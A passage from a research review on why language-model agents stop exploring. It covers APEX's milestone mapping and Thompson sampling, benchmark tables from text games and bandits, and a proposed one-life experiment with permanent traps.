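Agents can also stop exploring even where failure does no lasting damage. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that improve by keeping notes between episodes, without changing the model's weights. They tested one such agent, Reflexion, in a 5-by-5 maze for 20 episodes of ten steps. It settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found a reward of 80 elsewhere in the maze. An agent with no memory of earlier episodes scored lower on average but occasionally reached the 80.

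Li and colleagues call this "exploration collapse", and it resembles the hot stove effect. Reflexion's notes record what happened in past episodes but not what the agent has yet to try.

Their own method, APEX, keeps such a list. It maps milestones, showing which must come before others, and a step called Fork Discovery adds options that the agent noticed but never pursued. The agent then chooses a milestone by Thompson sampling, always trying unvisited ones first. APEX consistently reached the high reward in the maze and had the best final scores in all nine text-adventure games tested. The table gives average scores for three of these games over the last five of 50 episodes.

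| Agent | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 59.8 | 10 | 5 |
| APEX without Fork Discovery | 65 | 24 | 5 |
| APEX with occasional random choices | 48 | 35 | 1 |
| APEX with a bonus for rarely visited milestones | 59.7 | 43 | 12 |
| APEX with Thompson sampling | 73 | 46 | 29 |

Listing new options and choosing among them by uncertainty both helped. But APEX gives every unvisited milestone an infinite score, which is extreme optimism. This works in games that restart after each episode, but it would send the agent straight into a trap in an environment that doesn't restart. APEX also switches Fork Discovery off after a set number of episodes, so it needs an end date, as a risk schedule does. And it can't find strategies entirely outside what the agent has observed.

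*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reluctance to explore. Language-model agents attempted tasks in 30 text-based environments and then answered questions about each environment. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks. It correctly answered 63% of the questions about where things were, but only 36% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent learns by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues call the lack of proactive exploration a dominant bottleneck. Both studies used models from 2025, so newer ones may explore more.

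Agents don't always need an exploration bonus to explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model on reward alone to estimate the value of actions. The agent spent several episodes in each environment before moving to a new one, and could remember earlier episodes. They expected exploration to emerge if the environment repeated, the agent had memory, and training credited actions for rewards in later episodes.

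The first two conditions mattered most. In the table, an agent that knows the best action scores 1 and an agent that chooses at random scores 0.

| Average episodes before the environment changes | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Cutting the agent's memory also reduced its score to about zero. Removing credit for later episodes made little difference in the bandit but lowered the Frozen Lake score from 0.67 to 0.41.

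Information is worth collecting only if the agent can use it again, so an open-ended environment that changes completely each time gives a reward-seeking agent no reason to explore. A learnable environment, in which what the agent learns in old regions helps it predict new ones, might provide enough repetition. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on experience from uniformly random actions, so their experiment doesn't show that agents can manage without exploratory data. An agent in a world with traps couldn't collect its training data that way.

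### The missing experiment

Neither the APEX study nor Rentschler and Roberts varies a risk parameter, and the theorems on traps and mentors don't include one. Greenberg, Oh, Schubert, Wu and their colleagues did change the risk level, but only in mazes, battles, robot tasks and other fixed families of problems, where the agent could always start another episode after failing. These experiments therefore don't show whether changing α helps an agent that keeps meeting new situations and can ruin itself.

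A direct test would put agents in a world that keeps generating learnable regions, some with permanent traps, and give each agent one life. It would compare a constant α with one that falls, one that rises, one that varies with unfamiliarity, and one that is strict only for actions the agent can't undo. Researchers would need to count discoveries and traps separately, because an agent that avoids traps only by not exploring can still get a good combined score.

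The test would also need about 70 lives per setting to distinguish reliably between a 63% and a 40% chance of ending in a trap. By comparison, Oh, Schubert, Moskovitz and their colleagues used five or ten training runs.
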